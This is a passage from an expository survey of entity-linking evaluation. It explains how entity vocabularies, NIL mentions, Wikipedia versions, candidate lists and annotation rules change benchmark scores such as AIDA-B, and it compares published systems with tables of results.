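A small vocabulary should also have a disadvantage, since the system cannot link anything outside it. Whether this lowers the score depends on how the developers treat mentions that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

In this invented example, a local newspaper story has ten mentions, and all ten gold entities have Wikipedia pages. System A's small vocabulary lacks two of them, a village football club and its ground. System B's vocabulary covers all of Wikipedia.

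| | Right, of the 8 mentions that A covers | Right, of the other 2 | Score on 8 mentions | Score on all 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 7 | 0 | 87.5% | 70.0% |
| System B | 6 | 2 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

System A gets 87.5% if its developers drop the two mentions and 70% if they count them as errors, from the same predictions. The second score is the first multiplied by the share of mentions covered (0.875 × 0.8 = 0.70), so System A could never exceed 80% on the full story. Dropping the mentions is reasonable when studying how well System A uses context, but the newspaper needs all ten names and should prefer System B. The comparison is misleading if each paper drops only the mentions its own system can't cover, because a reader would then compare 87.5% with 80% and choose the system that linked fewer names correctly.

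Papers apply the term "in-KB" to different knowledge bases, so the term alone does not specify which mentions are scored. *Knowledge Graphs for Enhancing Large Language Models in Entity Disambiguation* (2025) counts a mention only if its gold entity is in the knowledge graph used, so using a different graph could change the set of test mentions. Yamada and colleagues count every mention that refers to a valid Wikipedia entry, whether or not LUKE's entity vocabulary includes that entry.

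Rücker and Akbik handled missing entities differently in two experiments. When they trained a version of BLINK on ZELDA, about 3% of the entries had no counterpart in BLINK's catalogue, so they removed those entries and the affected test mentions. When they tested VERBALIZED on three older news sets, MSNBC, ACE2004 and AQUAINT, about 15% of the gold labels were missing from its vocabulary. They first reported scores that counted the missing labels as errors, then added those labels to the vocabulary and tested again without retraining.

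| | MSNBC | ACE2004 | AQUAINT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing labels counted as errors | 74.7 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| Missing labels added to the vocabulary | 80.3 | 82.5 | 80.5 |

The average rises from 74.5 to 81.1. Had they dropped the affected mentions instead, it would have been about 88, assuming that the missing labels also account for 15% of the mentions. (The 15% refers to labels, so this is a rough estimate.)

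The choice can reverse a ranking. Averaged over these three sets and three others, VERBALIZED scores 77.9 before the labels are added and 81.2 afterwards. ChatEL, a system that prompts a language model to choose from a list, scores 80.7.

### Names that have no entry

NIL mentions are mentions of entities that have no entry in the knowledge base, such as the reporter in the football story's byline. Bast and colleagues found that NIL mentions make up 20% of the mentions in AIDA-B, 12% in MSNBC and 1% in KORE50, a set of 50 sentences written to be difficult. In the two test sets Bast and colleagues made, the shares are 18% for news and 13% for Wikipedia articles.

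Evaluations commonly treat mentions with no entry in the knowledge base (NIL mentions) in one of three ways. Most work on disambiguation leaves them out. Gillick and colleagues ignore them, and Wu and colleagues assume that every mention has a valid entry and leave NIL mentions to future work. Other tasks require the system to answer "NIL". Bast and colleagues, who evaluate end-to-end systems, count any link on a NIL mention as a false detection.

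Leaving NIL mentions out favours systems that always answer. A system that links every name in AIDA-B, and links correctly whenever the knowledge base contains the right entity, would have an in-KB accuracy of 100%, even though 1,131 of its 5,616 links would be wrong. Counting those links lowers its precision to 79.9% and its F1 to 88.8. A more cautious system that declines to link unfamiliar names would gain nothing under the in-KB rule for correctly skipping NIL mentions, and would lose one percentage point of recall for every 1% of in-KB names it wrongly skipped.

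Systems differ in how often they link NIL mentions. Bast and colleagues found that REL, an open-source linker from Radboud University, detects names almost as well as the best system they compared (an F1 of 82.3 against 82.7), but they list its frequent linking of NIL mentions as a weakness.

A NIL label can also become outdated. If Wikipedia's editors later write a page about the reporter, a system that correctly links to it is still marked wrong under the old annotation. Bast and colleagues annotated their own test sets with Wikidata partly for this reason. Wikidata has about ten times as many entries as Wikipedia, so fewer names lack an entry at the time of annotation.

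### Old annotations and a changing Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors add, rename, merge and delete pages, but most test sets stay the same. AIDA's annotations refer to the Wikipedia of 2010. When the TAC-KBP 2010 test came out, Wikipedia had around 3 million entries, compared with 5.7 million in the copy Gillick and colleagues used eight years later. To avoid what they call the "gradual rot" of older test data, Gillick and colleagues made an additional test set from 2018 news pages, collected at the same time as their copy of Wikipedia.

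Most of the missing labels that Rücker and Akbik found are missing because pages were renamed. For example, one gold label in AQUAINT is "Dave Richardson", a title that now leads to a list of people called David Richardson, including two cricketers. A system with a current vocabulary can identify the right cricketer and still be marked wrong, because his page has a new title. Adding the old title back only partly fixes the problem, since the vocabulary may then hold two entries for one man and the system may pick the wrong one.

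Updating the annotations is a better repair. Milich and Akbik did this for all of ZELDA's test sets, using the October 2022 Wikipedia. The update fixes the titles but doesn't undo Wikipedia's growth, and scores on the updated sets are no longer strictly comparable with older ones.

The age of the knowledge base can change which version of a system looks better. Van Hulst, Hasibi and colleagues (2020) released their linker, *REL*, in two versions, one using a 2014 copy of Wikipedia and the other a 2019 copy. *Unified Examination of Entity Linking in Absence of Candidate Sets* (Ong, Shavarani and Sarkar, 2024) tested both versions on the AIDA articles and on a set of news stories from 2020, which contains 924 entities new to the dataset.

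| Test articles | F1 with the 2014 Wikipedia | F1 with the 2019 Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA development set (1996 news) | 83.30 | 79.64 |
| AIDA-B (1996 news) | 82.53 | 80.10 |
| 2020 news | 71.69 | 73.54 |

The older version scores 2.4 points higher on AIDA-B and 1.9 points lower on the 2020 news. A developer who used AIDA-B to decide whether to update the knowledge base would have kept the old one, and users would have got worse results on current news.

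Besides their dates, the two versions differ in the numerical representations of words and entities that REL compares to find candidates that fit the context. The 2014 version takes these from Ganea and Hofmann, while van Hulst and colleagues trained new ones for the 2019 version. They attribute the 2019 version's lower scores to the new representations, because the right entry reached the shortlist less often. In their own disambiguation tests, the 2019 version scored 2.8 to 5.7 points lower on all six standard datasets.

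Weaker representations in the 2019 version would explain a loss on every test, but not its gain on the 2020 news. A vocabulary fitted to the standard tests could explain both the loss and the gain. Yamada and colleagues write that they built LUKE's vocabulary from the test sets' candidates, in a similar way to Ganea and Hofmann. If the 2014 version's representations cover only such entries, that version has an advantage on the standard tests but not on new ones. The 2019 version has no such restriction. Separating the effect of the Wikipedia date from that of the representations would take a third version, with the 2014 Wikipedia and the newer kind of representations.

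### Ten years of Wikipedia

*TempEL* (Zaporojets, Kaffee and colleagues, 2023) studied the effect of time with better controls. It used ten yearly copies of English Wikipedia, from 2013 to 2022, with training and test sets of equal size made from each. Every test set has 46,765 mentions of 10,000 entities that exist in all ten years, and 1,450 mentions of 373 entities that were new that year. The test sets leave out easy mentions, such as those whose gold entity is the most frequent meaning of the name.

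They fine-tuned BLINK's first stage on each year and tested every version on all ten. Their measure is the share of mentions for which the gold entity is among the 64 entries retrieved, so it concerns the search for candidates and not the final choice. For the entities that exist throughout, the first and last years look like this:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on 2013 | Tested on 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
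| 2013 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| 2022 | 79.0 | 76.0 |

Newer training data raises the score by at most one point, while moving from the 2013 test to the 2022 test lowers it by at least three, even for the version trained on 2022 data. Outdated training therefore explains little of the decline. Zaporojets and colleagues suspect that the growth of Wikipedia is the cause. They kept the number of test mentions constant but let the knowledge base grow, and found that the 64 retrieved entries became more alike over the years. That would again be an effect of vocabulary size, although they didn't test it by running the 2022 mentions against a knowledge base of the 2013 size.

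For new entities, the reported drop is much larger, up to 17.9 points, but scores do not fall steadily. They are around 91 on the 2013 test, mostly between 79 and 86 from 2014 to 2020, and around 72 in 2021, before rising again in 2022. COVID-19 caused much of the 2021 drop and accounted for 30% of that year's mentions of new entities. Most new pages require little new knowledge. Of 100 the team examined, about 68 were recurring events, such as the latest edition of a tennis tournament, and about 22 were extracts from existing pages.

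Recent training data helps with something as unfamiliar as the pandemic. The version fine-tuned on 2013 data scores 68.8 on the new entities of 2021, compared with 72.8 for the 2020 version and 76.1 for the 2021 version. AIDA-B does not measure this improvement because its stories are from 1996.

### Several catalogues for medicine

Biomedical researchers have no default catalogue comparable to Wikipedia. The largest catalogue, the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), merges many medical vocabularies into several million concepts. The MedMentions corpus links to UMLS and also has a version restricted to 21 types of concept from selected vocabularies. Two other common corpora use smaller catalogues. BC5CDR, which covers chemicals and diseases, links to the Medical Subject Headings that librarians use to index papers, and the NCBI Disease corpus links to a catalogue of diseases only.

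For the same disease name, a system may therefore have to choose among millions of concepts in one paper and a few thousand diseases in another. Restricting MedMentions to 21 types also removes the mentions of all other types from the test, as in the newspaper example. These corpora differ in text, annotation rules and catalogue, so a system's scores on two of them are not directly comparable. Even two scores on MedMentions are comparable only if both papers used the same version of the corpus and the same part of UMLS.

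## How candidate lists change the score

A candidate list narrows the choice much further than the entity vocabulary does, often to between seven and thirty entries per mention. Switching lists changed LUKE's score on AIDA-B by about two points, and the choice of list can matter far more on newer text.

### From link counts to a shortlist

Most lists start from Wikipedia's links. Hoffart, Yosef and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Disambiguation of Named Entities in Text*, counted how often each link text leads to each page. The text "Kashmir" leads to the region 90.91% of the time and to the Led Zeppelin song 5.45% of the time, which would fit 50 links and 3 links out of 55. These shares serve as estimates of the probability that a mention refers to an entity:

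p(entity | mention) = links with this text that lead to the entity / all links with this text

The developers then rank the entries by probability and cut the list off at some point. In a sentence about Jimmy Page playing "Kashmir", the right answer is the song, so a list with only the top entry would leave it out and make the mention unsolvable.

Ganea and Hofmann (2017), in *Deep Joint Entity Disambiguation with Local Neural Attention*, chose candidates in two stages. They averaged the probabilities from links in Wikipedia and in a large web corpus, and added names from YAGO, a knowledge base whose dictionary gives every meaning of a name the same probability. They kept the 30 most probable entries for each mention, then reduced these to seven by keeping the four most probable and the three that best matched the surrounding words. Seven was a compromise, since their system's running time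 grows with the square of the number of candidates.

A stricter cut that dropped every entry with a probability of 3% or less would have lowered the recall ceiling on AIDA-B from 98.2% to 91.8%. The gold entity is on their list for about 4,403 of the 4,485 mentions, but for 285 of those its probability is 3% or less. For example, "Montreal" has only a 2.1% probability of meaning the Montreal Canadiens, an ice hockey team.

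Other groups use much the same sources but combine them differently. For REL, van Hulst and colleagues add the link probability and the YAGO probability, capping the sum at 1. *Neural Collective Entity Linking* (2018) uses the larger of the two. Suppose one entry has a link probability of 20% and a YAGO probability of 25%, and another has 30% and 0%. Adding puts the first entry ahead (45% against 30%), while taking the larger value puts the second ahead (30% against 25%). Near the cut-off, the method determines which entry stays on the list.

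Developers also have to decide what to do with a name that has no candidate list. The system in *Probabilistic Bag-Of-Hyperlinks Model for Entity Linking* (2015) looks for the closest known name and leaves the mention unlinked if it finds none. Ganea and Hofmann leave such mentions unlinked but add a rule for people's names. If an article contains both "Peter" and "Peter Such", the shorter name gets the candidates of the longer one.

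The counts affect even the baseline that ignores context and always chooses the most probable entry. It gets 71.9% of AIDA-B right with Ganea and Hofmann's probabilities, while the most-frequent-sense baseline in ZELDA gets 63.5%. The eight-point gap must come from differences in the counts, the vocabulary and the updated annotations.

### The three lists in common use

Papers that report AIDA-B scores mostly use one of three lists.

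| List | Made from | Covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffart and colleagues | Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, redirects and links, collected in YAGO | names in YAGO |
| Ganea and Hofmann ("KB+Yago") | link counts from Wikipedia and the web, plus the YAGO dictionary | about 200,000 names |
| Pershina and colleagues ("PPRforNED") | Wikipedia titles, redirects and disambiguation pages, matched to names in each article | the 27,816 linked mentions in AIDA-CoNLL |

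Pershina, He and Grishman (2015), in *Personalized Page Rank for Named Entity Disambiguation*, built their candidate lists specifically for the AIDA-CoNLL articles. They used software to find expressions across each article that refer to the same thing, then replaced every mention with the longest of these. For example, a surname in the fifth paragraph could become the full name from the first. An entry became a candidate if its title matched the longer name, if the name redirected to it, or if it appeared on the disambiguation page for that name. A full name usually has far fewer meanings than a surname, so the lists can be short and still contain the right answer.

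This procedure used the text of the test articles and the positions of the mentions, including the annotators' decisions about which mentions had a Wikipedia entry. The paper describes no step that adds the gold entities to the list, but Ganea and Hofmann write that the list "artificially includes the gold entity". They cite the same observation by Globerson and colleagues from 2016, and leave the system out of their comparison for that reason. Yang, Irsoy and Rahman (2018), in *Collective Entity Disambiguation with Structured Gradient Tree Boosting*, say only that it is "unclear how candidates were pruned".

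The published scores do not settle the matter. LUKE scores 97.1 with the Pershina list, so at most about 130 gold entities are missing from it, but Ganea and Hofmann's general-purpose list misses only about 82. According to Yang and colleagues, the Pershina list differs from others by combining high recall with low ambiguity. To settle the matter, someone would have to rerun the procedure on the articles and compare the result with the published list.

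Yang and colleagues measured how much the list helps by running four versions of their system on AIDA-B with link-based lists and with the Pershina list. The simplest version resolves each mention separately, and the other three also use the other entities in the article.

| Version | Link-based lists | Pershina list | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each mention separately | 88.4 | 93.1 | 4.7 |
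| Whole article, standard search | 91.7 | 95.1 | 3.4 |
| Whole article, improved training | 92.4 | 95.5 | 3.1 |
| Whole article, search in both directions | 93.0 | 95.9 | 2.9 |

The simplest version with the Pershina list scores slightly higher than the most elaborate version without it. The list also narrows the gap between the simplest and the best version, from 4.6 points with the link-based lists to 2.8, presumably because the choice is easier and the other entities help less. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped the published results by list and compared systems only within a group.

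### Separating the list from the system

If a system always answers from its list, its accuracy is the product of two shares:

accuracy = recall ceiling × accuracy when the gold entity is listed

The second factor is easy to calculate when a paper reports both the accuracy and the ceiling. Milich and Akbik report both for ZELDA, whose candidate lists come from links and Wikidata aliases. These are the figures for GENRE, trained on ZELDA's data and limited to ZELDA's lists at test time.

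| Test set | Recall ceiling | GENRE's accuracy | Accuracy when the gold entity is listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDA-B | 91.1 | 78.6 | 86.3 |
| Tweets | 94.0 | 80.1 | 85.2 |
| Reddit comments | 98.3 | 91.5 | 93.1 |
| WNED-CWEB | 92.4 | 73.6 | 79.7 |
| WNED-WIKI | 98.8 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Overshadowed entities | 56.7 | 37.3 | 65.8 |

GENRE scores higher on tweets than on AIDA-B, but when the candidate list includes the gold entity, it picks that entity slightly more often on AIDA-B. The gap between the overall score and accuracy on these solvable mentions is largest for overshadowed entities. GENRE gets about two thirds of the solvable overshadowed mentions right, although its overall score of 37.3 suggests that it nearly always picks the more popular namesake. Of its roughly 567 errors on the 904 overshadowed mentions, about 391 were unavoidable because the lists lacked the gold entity.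 On AIDA-B, the lists account for about 400 of some 960 errors.

The formula fails if a system sometimes answers from outside its list. On ZELDA's test set of rare entities, GENRE scores 99.6 although the ceiling is 98.8. The most-frequent-sense baseline also exceeds the ceiling, scoring 99.4, so the cause may be how the software looks up names rather than GENRE itself. The formula is also limited to accuracy and doesn't apply to F1. A system that skips mentions with no candidates loses recall but not precision, so its F1 can exceed the ceiling.

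The lower ceiling helps explain LUKE's 11-point drop on AIDA-B under ZELDA's conditions. The ceiling is 98.2% with Ganea and Hofmann's list and 91.1% with ZELDA's, a difference of 7.1 points. If LUKE would have correctly linked 85% to 95% of the mentions lost in that gap, the missing entries account for six to seven of the 11 points. The smaller BERT model, the training data and the vocabulary would then account for the remaining four or five. This estimate is rough because the two lists also differ in their wrong candidates.

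Dividing by the ceiling does not make two systems with different candidate lists comparable, because the list affects both factors. Longer lists generally raise the ceiling but make the choice harder. A list containing only the gold entity would give every system 100% on the second factor.

A list can also lower a score. Milich and Akbik trained their version of Févry's system once with lists and once without. The two versions scored almost the same on AIDA-B, at 79.5 and 79.2. With lists, the score on rare entities rose from 63.8 to 87.6, but the score on overshadowed entities fell from 43.4 to 31.9. Without lists, the system could choose entries that the lists leave out.

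### Running published systems without their lists

Ong and colleagues tested how much published end-to-end systems depend on their candidate lists. They connected each system to GERBIL, a public platform for scoring entity linking, and first ran it as released. If only training code was available, they trained the system themselves. They left out six published systems, including those of Févry, Broscheit and Mrini, because code or trained models were missing or training would have taken too long.

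Adapting the systems to the same platform introduced errors. Some systems needed text already split into words, and skipping that step could lower F1 by up to 20 points. After the adjustments, every system except KnowBert came within 1.5 points of its published AIDA-B score, and KnowBert scored two to three points below its own.

Ong and colleagues then removed the candidate lists. If a system had a setting that worked without one, they used it. Otherwise they gave the system the same list for every mention, containing all 5,598 possible answers in their AIDA vocabulary with equal probabilities. Besides REL and GENRE, the table includes systems by Kolitsas and colleagues (2018), Feng and colleagues (2022), and De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), as well as KnowBert, E-BERT and EntQA. The 2020 news is testc, the test set from the comparison of REL's two versions.

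| System | AIDA-B, as released | AIDA-B, without its list | 2020 news, as released | 2020 news, without its list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EntQA | 84.3 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| GENRE | 82.8 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| De Cao, Aziz and Titov | 85.7 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 37.1 |
| Feng and colleagues | 86.5 | 32.6 | 65.1 | 27.5 |
| E-BERT | 84.8 | 18.8 | 65.9 | 17.6 |
| Kolitsas and colleagues | 82.4 | near 0 | 65.8 | near 0 |
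| REL, 2014 Wikipedia | 82.5 | near 0 | 71.7 | near 0 |
| KnowBert (better version on AIDA-B) | 71.7 | near 0 | 53.9 | near 0 |

Removing ready-made candidate lists doesn't lower EntQA's score, because EntQA doesn't use one. It searches all of Wikipedia for entries that fit the article, much as some systems built on large language models do. GENRE can generate a title without a candidate list, but its score on AIDA-B then drops by about four points.

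The systems whose scores collapse use their candidate lists for more than the final choice. Kolitsas's system, KnowBert, E-BERT and Feng's system consider every short stretch of text and use the lists to identify which ones could be names. When every stretch has the same 5,598 candidates, the lists no longer distinguish possible names from other text. E-BERT and Feng's system also represent a mention by the sum of its candidates' representations. If all mentions share one list, this sum is the same for each of them and can't help tell them apart.

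Another likely cause of REL's failure is that it keeps only the 30 most probable candidates before it uses the context. If all 5,598 candidates have the same probability, the choice of 30 is presumably arbitrary, and the gold entity would be among them for about one in 190 mentions. A score near zero is then no evidence that REL is bad at choosing between plausible entries.

The larger list also increased running time about 10-fold for KnowBert, 25-fold for E-BERT, 50-fold for Kolitsas's system and 90-fold for Feng's. The most common new error was a link to the wrong entity.

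Ong and colleagues conclude that modern systems depend excessively on candidate lists. This is right for anyone who wants to use the released software on a text or knowledge base without lists. But Ong and colleagues did not retrain the systems, so the results do not show how well the methods could work without lists. Févry's method, for example, also compares a mention's representation with those of the entries, and Milich and Akbik's version lost only 0.3 points on AIDA-B when they trained it without lists.

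### A better list for 1996 and a worse one for 2020

*SpEL* (Shavarani and Sarkar, 2023) gives the clearest evidence about the lists themselves, because the same trained model can run with any list or none. Its language model assigns each subword either an entity from a vocabulary of about 500,000 or no entity, and SpEL then merges neighbouring subwords that point to the same entity. Only at the end does it use a candidate list, which filters out predictions that are not on the mention's list and removes the mention altogether if the list is empty.

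Shavarani and Sarkar also made the newer test set, testc, from 131 Reuters articles published between 5 and 7 December 2020. Other researchers had already marked the names, and Shavarani and Sarkar linked 3,777 mentions to Wikipedia using the same procedure as the original AIDA annotations. The articles come from the same news agency and time of year as those in AIDA-B, but were published 24 years later. Ong and colleagues ran the large version of SpEL on both sets.

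| Candidate list | F1 on AIDA-B (1996 news) | F1 on testc (2020 news) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.25 | 77.54 |
| Ganea and Hofmann (KB+Yago) | 82.88 | 59.50 |
| Pershina and colleagues (PPRforNED) | 85.22 | 46.98 |

The three options rank in the opposite order on the new articles from the old ones. The Pershina list raises the score by 3 points on AIDA-B but lowers it by more than 30 on testc. A developer who chose a list by its AIDA-B score would have picked the worst of the three options for current news. All three rows use the same model, training data and vocabulary, so the list alone causes these differences.

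The way SpEL finds mentions helps explain the reversal. Without a candidate list, 92.5% of the stretches of text that SpEL's smaller model marks in AIDA-B are real mentions. The Pershina list raises this to 98.3% but lowers the share of mentions the model finds from 90.1% to 86.4%. The list covers only names that the annotators linked somewhere in AIDA-CoNLL, so an unlisted string in AIDA-B is usually a mistake, and SpEL gains by dropping it. In an article from 2020, an unlisted string is often a name that was not in the news in 1996, so SpEL drops a mention that it may have linked correctly.

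Ganea and Hofmann's list is much broader but has a similar problem with newer names and with newer entities that share an older name. They trained their system on a Wikipedia copy from February 2014, while SpEL was trained on one from August 2023. The filter can therefore discard an entity that SpEL has correctly identified.

De Cao, Aziz and Titov's system, which also uses the Pershina list, provides some confirmation. Its score falls from 85.7 on AIDA-B to 47.5 on testc, almost the same level as SpEL with that list. But candidate lists don't always lower the score this much. GENRE scores 75.6 on testc both with and without its list, a modified version of Ganea and Hofmann's. The two systems use their lists differently, and the modifications to GENRE's list may matter too.

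The score collapsed on testc with a version of the published Pershina list that Shavarani and Sarkar had to adapt. The original list gives each mention in each article its own candidates. No such lists exist for new articles, so Shavarani and Sarkar pooled the candidates of all mentions with the same wording. Running Pershina's procedure on the 2020 articles would probably give much better candidates, but nobody has reported that test. The original lists cover AIDA-B, where they raise the large model's score further, from 85.2 to 86.3.

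SpEL's score of 77.5 without a list is probably somewhat inflated, since its developers added the entities in their test sets to the vocabulary. Their best published AIDA-B score, 88.6, benefits even more from knowledge of the test, because it uses the original Pershina lists and a vocabulary of only 5,600 entries taken from AIDA. With the 500,000-entry vocabulary and no list, the large model scores 82.2.

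## How annotation and scoring rules change the score

De Cao and colleagues report that GENRE scores 93.3 on AIDA-B for disambiguation and 83.7 for end-to-end linking, where it also has to find the mentions. Tables that mix the two tasks are misleading. SpEL's best end-to-end score is 88.6, about five points higher than GENRE's, but SpEL looks about five points worse if the table lists GENRE's disambiguation score instead.

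The difference in task does not explain the whole 9.6-point gap. De Cao and colleagues trained the disambiguation version on 9 million Wikipedia links and the end-to-end version on the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They then fine-tuned both versions on AIDA. The two versions also used different candidate lists.

### Finding mentions and choosing entries

Suppose a test has G gold mentions. A system marks P stretches of text, D of them are gold mentions, and it links C of those to the right entry. Then:

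mention detection F1 = 2D / (P + G)

end-to-end F1 = 2C / (P + G) = mention detection F1 × C/D

C/D is the disambiguation accuracy on the mentions the system found. If both versions of GENRE chose entries equally well, GENRE's score of 83.7 would correspond to a detection F1 of about 90 (0.90 × 0.933 = 0.84).

In *A Fair and In-Depth Evaluation of Existing End-to-End Entity Linking Systems*, Bast, Hertel and Prange measured both factors for six systems and a baseline that ignores context. Their results are averages over AIDA-B, KORE50, MSNBC and two new test sets, so the formula holds only approximately. Ambiverse is a successor to the AIDA system, Neural EL is a research system from 2017, and TagMe is a 2010 linker for short texts such as tweets.

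| System | Mention detection F1 | Disambiguation accuracy | End-to-end F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReFinED | 82.7 | 89.2 | 73.3 |
| REL | 82.3 | 83.0 | 67.7 |
| GENRE | 74.2 | 87.4 | 64.6 |
| Ambiverse | 76.2 | 78.3 | 59.0 |
| Neural EL | 73.6 | 68.7 | 50.6 |
| Baseline | 74.0 | 63.8 | 46.3 |
| TagMe | 54.2 | 80.7 | 43.0 |

GENRE chooses entries better than REL but finds fewer of the mentions, so REL is ahead overall. TagMe has a higher disambiguation accuracy than Ambiverse but comes last, below the baseline. The figures in the accuracy column are not fully comparable, because each covers only the mentions that system found. A system that marks only easy names will have a high accuracy.

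TagMe scores low partly because it often links common nouns, which the annotators of most test sets leave unlinked. When Bast and colleagues removed those links, TagMe was still weak but beat the baseline on most of the test sets.

### Which words to link

Researchers disagree about which words a system should link. Rosales-Méndez, Hogan and Poblete (2020), in *Fine-Grained Entity Linking*, sent a questionnaire to researchers who had published entity linking papers. It reached 232 of them, and 36 replied. They saw two sentences with 38 possible mentions and chose one or more Wikipedia pages for each, or no link. They all agreed on only three mentions, saying that "Martin Bashir" and "Joe" should have a link and that "rock" in "rock bottom prices" should not.

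| Possible mention | Share who would link it |
| --- | --- |
| "Living with Michael Jackson", a documentary | 97% |
| "Michael Jackson" within that title | 75% |
| "he", meaning Michael Jackson | 56% |
| "gas" | 36% |
| "interview" | 19% |

The percentages are rough because there were only 36 replies, but even researchers who had published on the task split almost evenly on whether to link a pronoun.

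Test set makers have also answered these questions differently, and a system can lose points for following another group's rules. GENRE had the best average over eight end-to-end test sets, but on two of them, OKE15 and OKE16, it scored seven to eight points below the best earlier system. The annotators of those two sets linked pronouns and common nouns, which De Cao and colleagues did not train GENRE to do.

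Annotation and scoring rules can greatly change a system's measured precision. *ToMMeR* (2025) presents a system that finds mentions with the help of a large language model. Only 23.2% of the stretches it marked matched the gold annotations of standard test sets. The paper also reports precision when another language model judged whether each marked stretch named an entity, with the result corrected by human checks. Precision then rose to about 91% on one dataset and 87% on another. The judge used Wikipedia's broad definition of an entity, so the higher figures are for a more lenient task and don't show that the system would suit somebody who wants only names.

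### The country or the team

AIDA's annotators linked "Japan" in the football report to the team, but the older name-recognition annotation labels it a "location", which is also correct under its guidelines. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) explain in *CoNLL#* that the original guidelines treat a national team as a location if the text uses the country's name, but a local club named after its town as an organisation. A corrected version of the test set from 2020 changed national teams to organisations too, so the right label for "Japan" depends on the version used.

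AIDA's annotators did not always follow their own rule. Rücker and Akbik (2023) revised the whole corpus for *CleanCoNLL*, correcting 322 links and adding 1,955. They found "England" linked to the country in a sentence about the England manager calling up a player, so a system that correctly links it to the team loses a point. AIDA also never links "EU", for no clear reason.

In name recognition, 47% of a leading model's apparent errors were correct answers that had been scored against bad labels. The share was 6% with the revised labels. These figures do not cover linking.

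Corrected versions of the same test set can still differ. Rueda and colleagues compared two earlier corrections of the test articles and found 276 words with different labels. They then compared their own version with the 2020 correction and adopted its label in fewer than 5% of the disagreements, mainly because its developers had changed the guidelines as well as fixing mistakes.

"Moscow" raises the same problem in political news. In a sentence about gas supplies, 77% of questionnaire respondents would link it to the Russian government and 36% to the city. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could accept both, although most test sets accept only one.

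### When the gold answer is wrong

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how much a difference of a few points means. *CADEL* (2026), a corpus of Japanese administrative web pages, reports the F1 of one annotator's links scored against another's. When only exact links counted, F1 was 92.4 for one pair of annotators and 83.0 for another. When links to related entries also counted, it fell to 87.0 and 76.9. These figures are not a strict limit on what a system can score, because discussion between annotators can make the final gold standard more consistent than either person's work.

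Inconsistent annotation limits the score a system can reach. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) describes a set of clinical notes in which annotators linked a phrase in one text and left the identical phrase unlinked in another. Even a system that interprets the notes perfectly cannot reliably predict whether the annotators linked the phrase.

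Some researchers check the supposed errors by hand. In *It's All About the Confidence* (2026), a study of historical documents, 18 of 100 answers scored as false were correct. In most of those cases, the annotators had overlooked an existing entry. Another 23 answers were related to the gold entity, for example broader or narrower than it.

Such checks require judgement too. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) lists the KORE50 mention "Stefani" as an error in the gold standard, because the gold entity is Lady Gaga and the system answered Gwen Stefani. But the gold answer may well be right, since Lady Gaga's real first name is Stefani and KORE50 refers to people by parts of their names by design.

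### Two fairer test sets

Bast and colleagues found faults in all the widely used test sets they examined. AIDA-B has many sports reports, and only 5.5% of its mentions are longer than two words, which makes its mentions easy to find. In KORE50, 92% of mentions are single words. MSNBC's creator ran his own linker on news stories and corrected the output by hand, which could favour similar systems. The MSNBC annotations also link "U.S." in "U.S. builder" but not in "U.S. helicopter".

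They left out a fourth set, made for the linker DBpedia Spotlight, because its annotations seemed arbitrary. The annotators had to mark "all phrases that would add information to the provided text", and they linked "curved", "idea" and "house", but not "story" or "Russian".

For their own test sets, Bast and colleagues took 80 random Wikipedia articles (Wiki-Fair) and 40 random news articles (News-Fair). They annotated three consecutive paragraphs in each, which gave them many topics for a manageable amount of work. Systems can still read the whole article for context. Three rules deal with the disputes above:

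- **A list of types.** Annotators link an entity only if Wikidata classes it under one of 31 types, such as person, occupation, disease or sport. "Athlete" therefore counts as a mention, but "failure" does not.
- **Alternative answers.** In "Chatham, New Jersey", a system may link the whole phrase to the town, or link "Chatham" to the town and "New Jersey" to the state. If it splits the phrase, it gets credit for one correct answer, and only if both links are right.
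- **Optional mentions.** Dates and quantities neither earn nor lose points.

Bast and colleagues measured the effect of the alternatives by rescoring all systems with only the longer mentions as gold. The average F1 fell by 5.2% on Wiki-Fair and 3.7% on News-Fair, although the systems' output was the same. We can't tell from an average drop whether the ranking changed, which would depend on how often each system splits phrases. News-Fair also has only 275 non-optional mentions, so a single answer is worth about a third of a point.

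ReFinED had the best overall score, and its lead in finding mentions was largest on the two new sets. This is partly because it sometimes links lower-case words such as "athlete". Most of the other systems ignore these words, and linking them earns credit only on the new sets. The list of types therefore affects the result, even though anyone can inspect it.

Bast and colleagues sorted the errors with their own tool, ELEVANT (Bast, Hertel and Prange, 2022), which automatically assigns each error to a category, such as a wrong span or a place name that stands for something else. Place names like "Japan" for the football team were hard for every system. REL got 27% of them wrong, GENRE 28% and ReFinED 31%. The linker of De Cao, Aziz and Titov, trained only on AIDA articles, came second to ReFinED on AIDA-B but did very poorly on the other four sets.

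They also tried to reproduce published results. REL came within a point of its published scores on most test sets, and ReFinED was within 0.6 of the figures on its developers' project page. GENRE's fine-tuned model was 0.7 off on AIDA-B. The released GENRE model trained only on Wikipedia did very badly, although De Cao and colleagues had reported good results for it. The gaps were larger for older systems.

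| System and test | Published score | Reproduced score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TagMe, short Wikipedia texts | 76.2 | 57.5 |
| DBpedia Spotlight, its own test set, best settings | 56.0 | 33.6 |
| Neural EL, AIDA-B with mentions given | 82.9 | 78.8 |

These gaps are not evidence that the original figures were wrong, because Bast and colleagues could not reconstruct the split between training and test texts used for TagMe, and DBpedia Spotlight's developers have changed the system many times since its paper was published. But anyone who downloads one of these systems today should not expect to get the published score.

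### What GERBIL fixes and what it leaves free

When research groups write their own scoring programs, small differences between the programs affect the results. Röder, Usbeck and Ngonga Ngomo (2018), in *GERBIL*, note that some papers reported macro-averaged F1 and others micro-averaged F1 under the same name. Their platform does the scoring centrally. A user selects a task, test sets and systems, and GERBIL sends every system the same documents. Each system returns the position of every mention and an identifier for its entity. GERBIL then compares these with the gold annotations, calculates the measures and stores the experiment at a permanent web address.

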